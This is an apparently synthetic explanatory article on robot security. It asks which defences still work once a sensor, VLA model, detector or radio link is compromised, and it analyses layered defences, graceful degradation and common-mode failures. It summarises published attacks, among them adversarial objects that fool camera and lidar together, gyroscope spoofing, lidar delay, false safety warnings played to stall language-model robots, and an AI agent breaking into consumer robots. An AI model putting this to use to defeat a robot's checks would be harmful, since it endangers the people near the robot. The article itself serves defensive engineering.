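# How robot defences hold up when a sensor, model or communication link is compromised

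## How robots sense, decide and communicate, and where they are attacked

A robot is a machine that measures its surroundings, computes what to do next and moves. For decades, most industrial robots stood behind fences and repeated preprogrammed motions. Newer robots work among people in warehouses, hospitals and homes. They take orders over wireless networks, and a growing number run on neural networks that learned from recorded demonstrations. These changes give outsiders more ways to interfere. Most work in robot security aims to keep attackers out, but some researchers assume that an attacker already controls one part of the robot, such as a camera, a model or a radio link, and ask which safety mechanisms still work. Answering that question requires knowing how the parts fit together, because a false reading in one part usually causes damage elsewhere.

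### One signal, from lens to motor

An ordinary warehouse robot, invented here as an example, has one arm on a wheeled base and fetches boxes from shelves and drops them into a tote. A scene camera on a mast covers the whole work area, and a wrist camera covers the gripper. A lidar measures distances around the base by timing the return of laser pulses. Wheel odometry counts wheel turns, and sensors in each joint measure its angle and motor current. A neural network moves the arm, and an action filter checks commands just before they reach the motors, blocking or correcting any that break a safety rule. An emergency-stop button cuts power to the motors through its own wiring. A radio link connects the robot to the warehouse server, an operator's tablet and the other robots on the floor.

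An order arrives: put the blue box in the tote. First the robot has to reach the right shelf, and for that it needs a state estimate, a computed belief about its own position, its motion and its surroundings. Two sensors contribute. Say the wheels put the robot 10.0 metres along the aisle, with a typical error of 0.3 metres, while the lidar, matched against a stored map, puts it at 10.4 metres with a typical error of 0.1. A common method weights each measurement by one over the square of its typical error, which gives the wheels a weight of about 11 and the lidar a weight of 100:

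(11 × 10.0 + 100 × 10.4) / 111 ≈ 10.36 metres

The lidar therefore gets 90% of the weight in the estimate. This is sensible when nobody is tampering with the sensors, because the weights reflect how accurate each one is under those conditions. But it also makes the most accurate sensor the most useful one to tamper with. Anyone who can shift the lidar's reading by a metre shifts the estimate by about 90 centimetres, unless a further check rejects the reading.

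A conventional planner uses the state estimate to compute a route for the base. In this older, modular design, one program locates things, another plans a path, and a third follows it. An engineer can inspect the numbers that pass between them.

The arm works differently. Its network is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, write such a model as a probability distribution over the next action:

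π(aₜ | v≤ₜ, s≤ₜ, l)

Here v stands for the camera images up to time t, l for the instruction and aₜ for the action, such as a small movement of the gripper. The letter s stands for proprioception, the robot's measurements of its own body, such as joint angles and motor currents. Inside the model, a visual encoder turns pixels into lists of numbers, a language model combines those with the instruction, and an action decoder turns the result into commands. Some VLA models leave out s and work from images alone, so they have no body measurements that could contradict a false image. Some also produce a sequence of future actions from a single observation, which makes the motion smoother but means the arm moves on old information part of the time.

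Commands that pass the action filter go to the motion controller, which compares the target with the measured joint angles many times a second and adjusts the current in each motor. The arm moves, the view from both cameras changes, and the cycle starts again. Errors can carry over from one cycle to the next. If a box appears ten centimetres to the left of its true position, the arm reaches too far left, and the cameras capture a more unusual view for the next step.

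Only messages connect these stages. On many robots the messages pass through ROS 2, open-source software that carries data between programs, and an attacker who gets in between two programs can alter what the second one receives. Links to the outside carry orders, software updates, an operator's takeover commands and the positions of other robots. The weak point can be far from the robot. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that a researcher extracted a digital certificate from one Shark robot vacuum and found that it could be used to command other Shark vacuums in the same cloud region. The manufacturer fixed the flaw in July 2026 by changing its own servers, with no change to the vacuums.

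Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), drew on 89 studies of robot security and sorted the known attacks into seven layers. These are the physical machine, sensing, data processing, middleware such as ROS 2, decision-making, applications and the interface between people and the robot. The attacks clustered at the boundaries, where one layer accepts the output of another. Most of the studies looked at a single threat, and researchers typically tested sensor defences against one type of attack at a time. Researchers therefore know much less about how a false lidar scan affects the filter, planner and motors that come after it.

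### A dirty lens and a covered lens

Suppose dust settles on the scene camera. The picture turns grey and blurry, and the VLA model sometimes misjudges the edge of a box. This is a fault, an accidental component error whose timing and form nobody chooses.

Now suppose someone has covered the same lens with a transparent film carrying a carefully chosen pattern that makes the model consistently place the box ten centimetres too far to the left. This is a compromise, meaning that an attacker chooses what a component outputs, within stated limits. The limits matter because they determine what a defence can still rely on. Here the attacker controls only one camera's picture, so the wrist camera, the lidar and the joint sensors still give true readings that a defence can use.

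A simple check on picture quality would detect the dust, because dust lowers contrast, but it may well miss the film, which can leave the picture sharp and well lit.

Robot makers have good figures for faults, and it is tempting to reuse them. Say the camera misses an obstacle in one frame out of 1,000 and the lidar misses it in one scan out of 1,000. The chance that both miss it together is

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(lidar misses, given that the camera has missed)

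Dust on a camera lens does not affect a lidar, so the chance that the lidar fails when the camera has failed stays at about one in 1,000. Multiplying this by the camera's own one-in-1,000 chance of failure gives a one-in-a-million chance that both fail. But an attacker who designs an object to defeat both sensors can push both probabilities towards 1 for as long as the object stays in place, so the one-in-a-million figure does not apply to such an attack.

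*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cao and colleagues used 3D-printed shapes to fool a camera and a lidar at the same time. The shapes got past every detector they tested that combined the two sensors. A later group attacked camera, lidar and radar together with a single object. These experiments show that sensors relying on different physics can fail together under a deliberate attack, but they come from research on self-driving cars, and the same shapes may not work in a warehouse aisle.

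Safety engineers don't assume that sensors fail completely independently. A careful analysis accounts for fog, for example, which degrades a camera and a lidar at once. But these allowances are based on records of past failures, and an attacker may cause combinations of failures that aren't in those records.

There is a second problem, which remains even with a single sensor. A reliability figure is an average, taken over the faults that dust, wear and weather tend to produce. Let safe(x) equal 1 if the robot keeps to its safety rules when the camera delivers picture x, and 0 if it does not. Then

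reliability = the average of safe(x) over the pictures that faults produce

resistance to attack = the minimum of safe(x) over the pictures the attacker can produce

A defence can score 0.999 on the first line and 0 on the second, because one bad picture is enough to bring the second score to 0. An attacker can also time the error for when a worker leans over the tote, whereas dust causes errors at random, mostly when the arm is nowhere near anyone.

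Reliability figures are still useful, because dust is far more common than sabotage and a robot that can't cope with dust is of little use. But the figures don't measure how well a robot withstands an attack.

### False data and missing data

An attack on a component either makes it deliver false data (an integrity attack) or stops it from delivering data in time to be useful (an availability attack). For sensors and receivers, these are usually called spoofing, or feeding in false signals, and jamming, or drowning out the true ones. Li, Zheng and colleagues collect cases in which researchers spoofed gyroscopes with sound at the sensing element's resonant frequency, making them register rotation that never happened. Other researchers jammed ultrasonic distance sensors with loud noise.

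Missing data is generally easier to detect than false data. A timer can register that no lidar scan has arrived for half a second, but a false scan arrives on schedule and in the right format, so only a comparison with something else can expose it. In practice, the two problems overlap. The noise that jammed the ultrasonic sensors caused missed obstacles, and if software treats "no echo" as "nothing there", missing data becomes false data. Delayed data can also mislead, even when every measurement in it is real. In an attack named DejaVu, delaying the lidar data by one frame cut an object detector's accuracy score by 88.5%. False data can also stop a robot from working. Steinberg and Gal stalled robots that run on language models by playing short, plausible safety warnings to them.

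The Vision 60, a four-legged robot used by armed forces and security teams, has flaws of both kinds. According to an advisory from Spain's cybersecurity agency INCIBE, which Modern Robotics & A.I. summarises, anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it and change its sensors without a login. Another flaw could let an attacker on the local network cut off the real operator and stop them from regaining control. INCIBE knew of no fix.

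For the warehouse robot, the two kinds of attack would look roughly like this.

| Part | What it supplies | If the data are false | If the data are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene camera | View of shelf, tote and people | Objects or people in the wrong place, or absent | No overview; close view remains |
| Wrist camera | Close view of the gripper | Gripper closes off target | Arm works from the distant view alone |
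| Lidar | Distances around the base | Wrong position; phantom or hidden obstacles | Position error grows as wheel errors add up |
| Wheel odometry | Distance travelled | Steady drift in the estimate | Position depends on lidar alone |
| Joint sensors | Joint angles, motor currents | Arm is not where the controller computes it to be | Controller cannot steer the arm reliably |
| VLA model | Arm commands | Well-formed but harmful movements | Arm receives no new commands |
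| Action filter | Blocked or corrected commands | Unsafe commands reach the motors | Every command passes, or none does, depending on the design |
| Emergency stop | Power cut to the motors | Stops that nobody asked for | A button that does nothing |
| Radio link | Orders, updates, messages | Orders from an impostor | Robot has only its last instructions |

### How realistic a compromise is

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of known security flaws in robots, drones and the AI software they use. Its first analysis uses data up to 16 November. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that 897 of the 1,134 records the group assessed (79%) described flaws that attackers could exploit over a network or from nearby, for example over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Only 8 described flaws that required someone to touch the hardware.

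The database holds 255 robot-specific records. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of them, just under half, compared with 90% of the records for AI software. An attacker could exploit 167 of the 255 over a network with no login and no action by the user, and the group judged that 81 could have serious physical safety effects.

These numbers count flaws, so they don't show how many robots in service are open to attack. A flaw without a confirmed fix may also have one that nobody documented. The security firm VicOne, which helped build the database, sells services that help robot makers find and manage such risks, according to The Robot Report, so it may benefit when the risks look large. But the figures also understate the risk, because a list of software weaknesses mostly leaves out attacks like the film on the lens, which need no software flaw. Even heavily discounted, the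 figures still include many robot flaws with no known fix.

Security flaws have been found in real versions of both the warehouse robot's arm and its wheeled base. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* covers a flaw in the controller software of Universal Robots, which makes arms that work beside people. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. With one optional service switched on, anyone who could reach the controller over the factory network could run commands on it without a password. The company has released a patch. For the wheeled base, GCVE's *CVE-2020-10270* (2020) records hard-coded login details on the control dashboard of MiR's mobile robots. Humanoids can be attacked too. SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026) outlines a 2026 takeover of Unitree's G1 from Bluetooth range.

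There is much less evidence of criminals doing this. Surve and colleagues knew of no major public attack on a humanoid as of August 2025, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had no reports of anyone exploiting the Universal Robots flaw when it was disclosed. The case for taking compromise seriously rests on what researchers have shown to be possible and on how much easier it is becoming. Breaking into a robot used to take a specialist. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, argue that generative AI has removed that barrier, based on tests of consumer robots including lawnmowers, powered exoskeletons and window cleaners. Their AI agent received only the name of each product and access to it, with no documentation or earlier research, according to IOActive (2026), a security firm whose researcher contributed to the paper. Alias Robotics, the company behind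 the study, also built the agent, so it had good reason to want a favourable result. But the finding is consistent with how AI models perform on other software. Anthropic's Claude models found 11 of 21 known historical bugs in a body of code without any hints.

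## What graceful degradation means for a defence

If an attacker may already control part of a robot, its designers have to decide beforehand what the robot should still do and what it should give up. Engineers who deal with accidental faults have long faced the same decision, but they use their terms for it loosely. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) found that some authors apply "fail-operational" to systems that carry on as normal, and others to systems that keep just enough working to reach a safe stop.

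### Four responses to a bad lidar

Suppose the lidar on the warehouse robot's base starts giving wrong distances.

Fault masking means combining redundant parts so that an error never reaches the output. If the base had three lidars and always used the middle reading, one wrong reading would make almost no difference, and the robot would drive on without reacting to the fault.

A fail-safe robot stops doing its job and enters a defined state in which it poses no unreasonable risk. For the base, that usually means standing still with the brakes on.

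A fail-operational robot stays safe and keeps doing its job at full specified performance. It can do this by masking the fault or switching to a spare lidar, for example.

Graceful degradation means that a robot loses some capability in limited, known steps while its stated safety properties still hold. For example, a mobile base might slow from 1.5 metres per second to 0.3 and keep out of aisles where people are working.

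Stolte and colleagues use "fail-degraded" for nearly the same idea, and they separate the cases with two quantities. For a combination of faults f, the operability o(f) is 1 if the system is safe and doing its job, 0 if it is safe but has stopped doing its job, and −1 otherwise. The second quantity, p(f), is the performance still available:

fail-operational: o(f) = 1 and p(f) ≥ normal performance

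fail-degraded: o(f) = 1 and p(f) < normal performance

fail-safe: o(f) = 0

fail-unsafe: o(f) = −1

The label can depend on whether it describes a component or the whole system. In one of their examples, two electric motors steer a car, and a faulty motor switches itself off, which makes that motor fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor can supply all the required force alone, and fail-degraded if it can supply only enough to drive safely.

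A label also holds only for stated combinations of faults. Car makers often assume one fault at a time. The warehouse robot has nine parts that an attacker might target, counting its sensors, model, filter, emergency stop and radio link, so there are 2⁹ − 1 = 511 combinations with at least one bad part. A one-fault assumption covers nine of these, which may be adequate for dust and wear, but an attacker can look for one of the other 502. Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007) made a similar point about large computer systems in *Graceful Degradation Via Versions*. They argued that fault tolerance assumes a limit on simultaneous failures and real systems sometimes exceed it, so designers should plan for what happens beyond the limit.

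### Weaker guarantees, chosen in advance

Herlihy and Wing (1991), in *Specifying graceful degradation*, offered a way to write such a plan down. A designer lists the conditions the program relies on and attaches a specification to each set of conditions that might hold. The program must meet its preferred specification when all the conditions hold, and a weaker one that permits "undesired but tolerated" behaviour when some fail. Their examples included security breaches as well as crashes.

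A plan for the warehouse robot might consider whether the lidar readings and the scene camera's picture are each accurate. Here is an invented example.

| What still holds | What the robot may do |
|---|---|
| Lidar and camera | Drive at 1.5 m/s, use the arm |
| Lidar only | Drive at 0.5 m/s, arm folded |
| Camera only | Base parked, arm moves slowly |
| Neither | Base parked, arm still |

The top row is the strongest and the bottom row the weakest, but neither middle row is stronger than the other. Mathematicians call such a partial ranking a lattice, so Herlihy and Wing named their method the relaxation lattice. The plan is graceful because a rule holds in every row, for instance that the arm never presses on a person with more than a set force.

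A plan like this is useful only if the robot can tell which row applies. If an attacker replaces the camera feed with a plausible old recording, the second row applies, but the robot keeps following the first.

### Losing the task and losing the protection

A compromise can degrade how well the robot works, how well its defences protect it and the people nearby, or both.

Suppose an attacker gains control of one lidar on the three-lidar base described earlier. The middle reading stays close to the truth, so deliveries continue at full speed. But the number of further compromises the robot can tolerate has dropped from one to zero, because an attacker who controls two lidars can choose the middle reading.

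*Cybersecurity and Embodiment Integrity for Modern Robots* (Giaretta and Loutfi, 2024) contrasts two compromised robots. The first is a wheeled robot whose only arm an attacker has switched off. It can't pick anything up, but it can still drive without hitting things. The second is a humanoid whose gyroscope an attacker has tampered with, which may fail at its patrol and also fall over. Slowing the gyroscope's messages just enough may topple the robot, and is harder to detect than switching the gyroscope off.

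Giaretta and Loutfi separate harm to the task from harm to the robot's body. Loss of protection needs its own category, because it may harm neither for weeks. A disabled action filter, for example, makes no difference until the first dangerous command arrives. A defence degrades gracefully if its protection shrinks in known steps and the robot's permitted actions shrink accordingly. A mobile base with one bad lidar should slow down even though it could still drive at full speed.

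### When may the robot carry on?

Giaretta (2026), in *A Formal Resilience Framework for Cyber-Physical Embodied Systems under Device-Level Cyberattacks*, turned this sort of judgement into a calculation that a robot can repeat as it works. The designers list its devices, its tasks and its goals for protecting its body, such as avoiding collisions. They rate each device for each task and goal: 0 if it plays no role, 1 if it is important and 2 if it is required. An intrusion detector, software that looks for signs of attack, gives each device d a confidence score I(d) from 0 to 1. Devices whose score exceeds a threshold κ(d) form the compromised set:

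S = { d : I(d) > κ(d) }

Required devices have a lower threshold than other devices (0.4 compared with 0.8 in Giaretta's example), so weaker evidence is enough to put them in S. The robot then runs three tests, each of which returns 1 (yes) or 0 (no).

- Tolerable disruption, δ(S), is 1 if S contains no device that the current tasks and goals require.
- Tolerable degradation, γ(S), is 1 if a performance score ψ(S), from 0 to 1, is at or above a threshold θ. The threshold is higher when S contains a required device.
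- Feasible mitigation, μ(S), is 1 if the robot can isolate, reconfigure or replace some of the devices in S so that what remains passes the other two tests.

The main theorem combines them:

the robot is resilient if and only if (δ(S) = 1 and γ(S) = 1) or μ(S) = 1

If it isn't resilient, it must enter a safe state or halt.

Giaretta gives the example of a robot with eight cameras and four arms that has to fetch a blue cube. One camera and one arm are required. An attack disables two spare cameras and a spare arm, but the assumed performance score is 0.95 against a threshold of 0.75, and the robot carries on. The attack then also disables the required camera. The assumed score of 0.9 still clears a stricter threshold of 0.85, but δ is now 0 because a required device is compromised. The robot gives the required role to a healthy spare camera. It is then resilient again because S contains only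 non-required devices.

The theorem follows almost directly from Giaretta's definition of "resilient". It usefully shows that the tests fit together, but it can't show that a robot passing them is safe. Giaretta assumes that the ratings are correct and complete, and doesn't model the detector's errors. If the detector misses a compromised camera, the camera never enters S, and the robot passes as if the camera were uncompromised.

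The camera swap has a similar weakness, because the robot could promote a spare camera that then fails its next check. The test for a feasible mitigation uses the set S from before the swap, when a spare with a score of 0.6 counts as clean because its threshold is 0.8. Once the spare takes over the required role, its threshold falls to 0.4 and it counts as compromised.

### Eight simulated attacks

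Imrell, Miotto and colleagues (2026), in *RobResilience*, programmed the framework, with Giaretta among the authors, and tried it on a simulated PR2, a wheeled service robot with two arms. Giaretta had left the performance score open. They chose

ψ(S) = exp(−(α₂ × k₂ + α₁ × k₁))

where k₂ is the number of compromised devices that the task requires, k₁ is the number of other compromised devices, and the two α values set how much each one costs. Say the robot is driving to a target and an attacker stops both arms, which the drive doesn't require. At a rate of α₁ = 0.20,

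ψ = exp(−0.20 × 2) = exp(−0.4) ≈ 0.67

That is below the 0.72 threshold, so the robot halts. If it can restore one arm, the score rises to exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.82 and the robot finishes the drive.

Their eight scenarios covered the possible combinations of the tests.

| Scenario | Parts attacked | Required part hit? | Performance tolerable? | Repair available? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both arms | No | Yes | Not needed | Done |
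| 2a | Both arms | No | No | No | Halted |
| 2b | Both arms | No | No, then yes | Yes | Done |
| 3a | Left wheels | Yes | Yes | No | Halted |
| 3b | Wheels, arms, grippers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| 3c | Left wheels | Yes | Yes | No | Halted |
| 4a | Left wheels, left arm | Yes | No | No | Halted |
| 4b | Left wheels, left arm | Yes | No, then yes | Yes | Done |

In scenario 4b, the robot recovered the wheels and finished 1.8 seconds late. Imrell and colleagues conclude that the program behaves as the definitions require. That seems right for most of the scenarios, but the result is modest because the test setup made the problem easier. They set both detection thresholds to zero, so the detector caught every attack. Giaretta's rule that required devices have a lower threshold than the rest can't hold when both are zero, as they acknowledge. They also assumed that nobody could tamper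 with the detector or the software running the tests, and that a repair removes the attack completely. All the attacks hit wheels, arms or grippers, and none fed the robot a false picture or a false distance, which is the hardest kind of attack to detect.

The write-up also contradicts itself in places. The text describes scenario 1 with a rate of 0.04 per arm, but the parameter table lists 0.20, which would have halted the robot. The text describes a failure in scenario 4b, but the table lists 0.04, which gives a score of about 0.83, above the 0.80 threshold. Those two table entries appear to be swapped. Scenario 3b ends as done in the text but as halted in the summary table. For 3a and 3b, the listed values give a score of at most 0.67 once the left wheels are compromised, far below the listed threshold of 0.99, yet both are listed as tolerable. These errors don't invalidate the framework's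 logic, but scenarios 3a and 3b are weak evidence about tolerable performance.

A bigger concern is that ψ is a count of devices, not a measure of the robot's performance. Scenarios 1 and 2a had the same task, the same attack and, in the text, the same thresholds. Only the cost per arm differed, yet one robot arrived and the other halted. A measured curve of performance against the number of compromised parts would be a sounder basis for the score.

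### When standing still is dangerous

In the simulation, a robot with no available repair halted. Halting is reasonable for a PR2, which is on wheels. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a survey from July 2026, lists robots for which it isn't: those that are balancing, carrying a person, or holding something hot or fragile.

 

A humanoid will fall if its motors lose power, and a defence has very little time to choose a response. If the robot is modelled as a pole with all its weight one metre above a pivot, an uncorrected lean of one degree grows to about ten degrees in one second.

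Such a robot needs a minimum-risk condition, the safest state it can reach from where it is. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists several ways to reach it: a controlled retreat, moving to a stable support, continuing with less force, putting the load down safely, or steadying itself briefly. A robot lifting a patient might lower the patient back onto the bed. That takes working motors, some trustworthy sensing and enough battery, so designers must protect these as part of the defence. If the radio link fails, the robot should lose the abilities that depend on it and keep local control of balance, load support and braking.

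The safest state a robot can reach may still not be safe, and designers hide this when they label every fallback "safe". Stolte and colleagues point out that a minimum-risk condition can exceed the accepted level of risk. If an attack stops the robot from reaching the bed, lowering the patient to the floor may be the best option, but the robot would still count as fail-unsafe.

If the robot can still do some useful work, it can enter a restricted mode instead. It can slow down, work in a smaller area, hand more decisions to a person or disable the skills that rely on the suspect sensor. Leaving this mode should be harder than entering it. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, the robot must first restore the conditions its task depends on, and the people who govern its deployment should decide whether it may resume. For the warehouse robot, that could mean re-establishing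 its position, checking what the gripper is holding and waiting for a supervisor's approval.

An attack calls for one more condition, which is that a repair alone should not be enough for the robot to resume work. Wiping a dusty lens removes the cause of the fault, but restarting a hacked wheel controller may leave the attacker's access intact. In scenario 3b, the simulated robot went through four rounds of attack and recovery in under 49 seconds. A real robot that resumed work after every repair would let the attacker decide when it started and stopped.

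### Halting as the attacker's goal

In scenario 2a, stopping two arms that the robot didn't need was enough to end its drive. In 3c, the robot scored 0.86, above the threshold of 0.80, but the run was still halted because the left wheels were a required device with no repair available. An attacker who only wants the robot out of action could exploit either rule, much as researchers have stalled robots by playing them false safety warnings.

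The lower detection threshold for required devices adds to the problem. It catches real attacks sooner, but an attacker then needs only to make the most important camera look suspicious, without controlling its picture. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) counts both false alarms and missed alarms as failures of the detector.

Halting in 2a is defensible, because two hacked arms suggest that someone is inside the robot's network and could take over the wheels next. But this depends on how easily an attacker can get from the arms to the wheels, which the performance score doesn't measure. The robot could fold or lock its arms, slow down and finish the drive if the wheels have an isolated controller, but stopping is wiser if everything shares one network.

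A halt shouldn't automatically count as graceful degradation. A robot should give up capability in proportion to what an attacker could do with the compromised part. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends separating justified interventions from unnecessary interruptions when counting failures that harmed nobody. The same distinction would help identify defences that attackers can easily trigger.

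### A finished task with the protection gone

The opposite failure is easier to miss. Suppose the warehouse robot's action filter crashes on Monday and lets every command through. The robot delivers 500 boxes that week, and nobody is hurt because the model happens to issue no dangerous command.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes a stricter measure than counting deliveries:

safe-success rate = tasks completed with no unacceptable violation / all tasks tried

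The measure would catch a robot that delivered a box by shoving someone aside. But if it counted only physical violations, the robot with the dead filter would still score 100%, because losing the filter caused none. The measure therefore has to count the loss of a required protection as a violation in itself.

Masking has the same weakness. Avižienis and colleagues warned that it can conceal a progressive and eventually fatal loss of redundancy. They noted that practical systems therefore usually combine it with error detection. The base with three lidars should report any lidar whose readings keep differing from the other two, even while the middle reading is fine.

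If the robot completes a task while it is not resilient, Imrell and colleagues' program changes the result from "done" to "halted". This prevents a lucky run from counting as a success, but it also makes the record ambiguous, since "halted" can then describe a robot that never stopped moving. In scenario 3a, the attack came at about 5 seconds and the run ended at about 103. Recording the state of the protection in a separate entry would be clearer than changing the task's label.

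Within Giaretta's framework, the designers could list the action filter as a device and rate it 2 for avoiding collisions. Losing the filter would then make δ equal 0, and the robot would have to switch to a backup or enter a safe state. The system would still need a way to detect the loss. One option is to regularly send the filter a command it should block, with the motors disconnected from the test, and check that the filter blocks it.

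That check can fail too, and so can the detector. Avižienis and colleagues observed that fault-tolerance mechanisms need protection from faults that might affect them. In Imrell and colleagues' simulation, the detector and the resilience software are not on the list of devices an attacker can reach. On a real robot, an attacker who reached either one could keep the result at "resilient" for as long as the attack lasted.

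## Which components each defence depends on

Every defence has a trusted base, the components that must behave correctly for the defence to work. In the PR2 simulation, the trusted base included the attack detector and the resilience software. The quickest way to predict whether a defence will hold is to compare its trusted base with what an attacker controls.

A defence survives the compromise of a component if that component is outside its trusted base, or if the defence can tolerate a limited number of false inputs and the attacker controls no more than that number. For example, a defence that uses the middle reading from three lidars can tolerate one false lidar. In general, outvoting q false sensors takes more than 2q sensors in total. But only one program picks the middle reading, so if an attacker controls that program, the defence fails even when all three lidars are accurate.

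### Trusted bases on the warehouse robot

Suppose the warehouse robot has a full set of defences, including two that check its plans before it moves. One is a plan verifier, a program that tests a plan against written safety rules. The other is an AI judge, a language model that reads the plan and approves or rejects it.

| Defence | What must be correct | Needs the state estimate? |
|---|---|---|
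| Vote among three lidars | Any two lidars, voting program | No |
| Comparison of lidar with wheels | Either lidar or wheels, comparison program | No |
| Plan verifier | Verifier program, rules, state estimate | Yes |
| AI judge | Judge's model and instructions, state estimate | Yes |
| Action filter: speed limit | Filter program, joint sensors | No |
| Action filter: distance from people | Filter program, state estimate | Yes |
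| Software isolation | Operating system, permission settings | No |
| Authenticated radio link | Secret keys, sender's computer | No |
| Retreat to a parking bay | Controller, motors, brakes, state estimate | Yes |
| Emergency stop | Button, wiring, brakes, a person who notices the danger | No |

Four of the ten defences need the state estimate, so one false estimate can disable all four at once. This is called a common-mode failure.

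Each trusted base is also larger than its list of components, because it includes the inputs those components rely on. The plan verifier never reads a lidar scan, but it depends on the lidar because it uses this robot's position estimate, which gives the lidar 90% of the weight. If ROS 2 carries the estimate between programs, the verifier depends on that connection too.

The action filter has two rows because its rules depend on different components. A false state estimate that omits a person can defeat the distance rule, but the speed limit still holds because it uses only the joint sensors. Two defences that don't need the state estimate can still share another component. For example, the voting program and the filter may run on the same computer, and an attacker who controls its operating system controls both. The emergency stop would still work because it has its own wiring, but someone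 has to press it in time.

### The case for several layers

Designers stack defences because none of them is good enough alone. The argument has three steps:

1. Each layer stops some attacks.
2. The layers fail independently, so an attack that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the next.
3. Therefore very few attacks get past all of them.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates how much the benefit of combining protections depends on whether they fail independently. Ten protections that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail in the same conditions. In the second case, nine of the ten add no protection.

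Designers can test a layer alone to check that it stops some attacks. Showing that the layers are independent is harder, and this is the weakest part of the argument for layered defence. Independence would also not be enough if, as Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, individually safe actions can add up to something dangerous. An attack could then pass every layer even though no layer misclassified any step.

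Say the warehouse robot relies on its plan verifier, its AI judge and its distance filter, and each misses 10% of attacks. If they are independent, the share of attacks that passes all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose 5% of attacks corrupt the state estimate and so get past all three layers, while the other 95% face three independent layers as before:

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095, or about 5.1%

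If 5% of attacks corrupt the estimate that all three layers use, 5.1% of attacks succeed, 51 times as many as if the estimate were never corrupted. Each layer then misses 14.5% of attacks overall, but even if each missed only 10%, 5.0% of attacks would still succeed. Adding a fourth layer that used the same estimate would lower the success rate only from 5.1% to 5.0%. Protecting the estimate so that only 1% of attacks corrupt it would lower the rate to 1.1%.

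Even 5.1% may be optimistic, because the 5% describes a mixture of attacks, and attackers can change the mixture. An attacker who finds that a forged state estimate works, and who can forge it again, will do so every time.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The classic evidence against assuming independence comes from ordinary software. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Voting works best if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson directly tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

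Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to qualify. Knight and Leveson then ran the versions on a million more cases and compared 241 outputs per case with those of a reference program.

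Six versions never failed, and the average version failed on 0.07% of cases. At these rates, two or more versions would have failed together in about 127 cases if their failures had been independent. They did so in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight versions failed.

Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one overlooked a possible arrangement of the points when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. In the early analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities.

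A theory published by Eckhardt and Lee in 1985 helps explain the result. Some inputs are harder than others, and they tend to be hard for everyone. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. For two programs written separately,

P(both fail) = average of θ(x)² = (average of θ(x))² + variance of θ(x)

Multiplying the failure rates gives only the first term on the right. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each program independently fails on half of those, and neither fails on anything else. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. Multiplying these rates gives a joint failure rate of 0.0025%, but the true rate is 0.25%, a hundred times higher. An attacker who sends only hard inputs would defeat both programs a quarter of the time.

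Supporters of N-version programming, including Algirdas Avižienis, later a co-author of the 2004 taxonomy of dependable computing, objected to the experiment. They argued mainly that the students had worked casually on a small problem, with too little testing, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson said they could find no sign that the critics' own study had tested independence or published failure rates. They added that its 64-page specification had dictated the algorithms, leaving programmers less room to differ. They also pointed to a NASA-led group, including one of the critics, that had already tested 20 programs from four universities for *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. That group had also found that failures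 were not independent.

The objection about scale has some merit, because the programs were a few hundred lines each and Knight and Leveson said that their result might not extend to other software. They found that multiplying failure rates can make a system look far more reliable than it is, but they did not conclude that voting is useless.

Programs written by AI coding agents also fail together more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to agents from several companies and obtained 48 working versions in three programming languages. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently. The most common mistake was to compute the circle passing through three points when the specification called for the smallest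 circle containing them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a majority vote of three. The worst single version failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 for the worst group of three. Those 419 failures probably occurred in cases where two of the three versions made the same mistake, which a vote can't correct.

Designers cannot rely on measurements of their own systems to show that failures are independent when the stakes are high enough. US regulators want failures of critical airliner systems to be so rare that the practical limit is about one per billion hours, and observing one machine for that long would take 114,000 years. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, concludes that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. Designers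 therefore have to look for shared causes of failure directly, and on a robot the state estimate is an obvious place to start.

### A correct verifier with a forged world state

Suppose one of the warehouse robot's rules is never to be in an aisle with a person. A plan verifier might express it in temporal logic, a notation for what must be true over time:

G ¬(robot in aisle 4 ∧ person in aisle 4)

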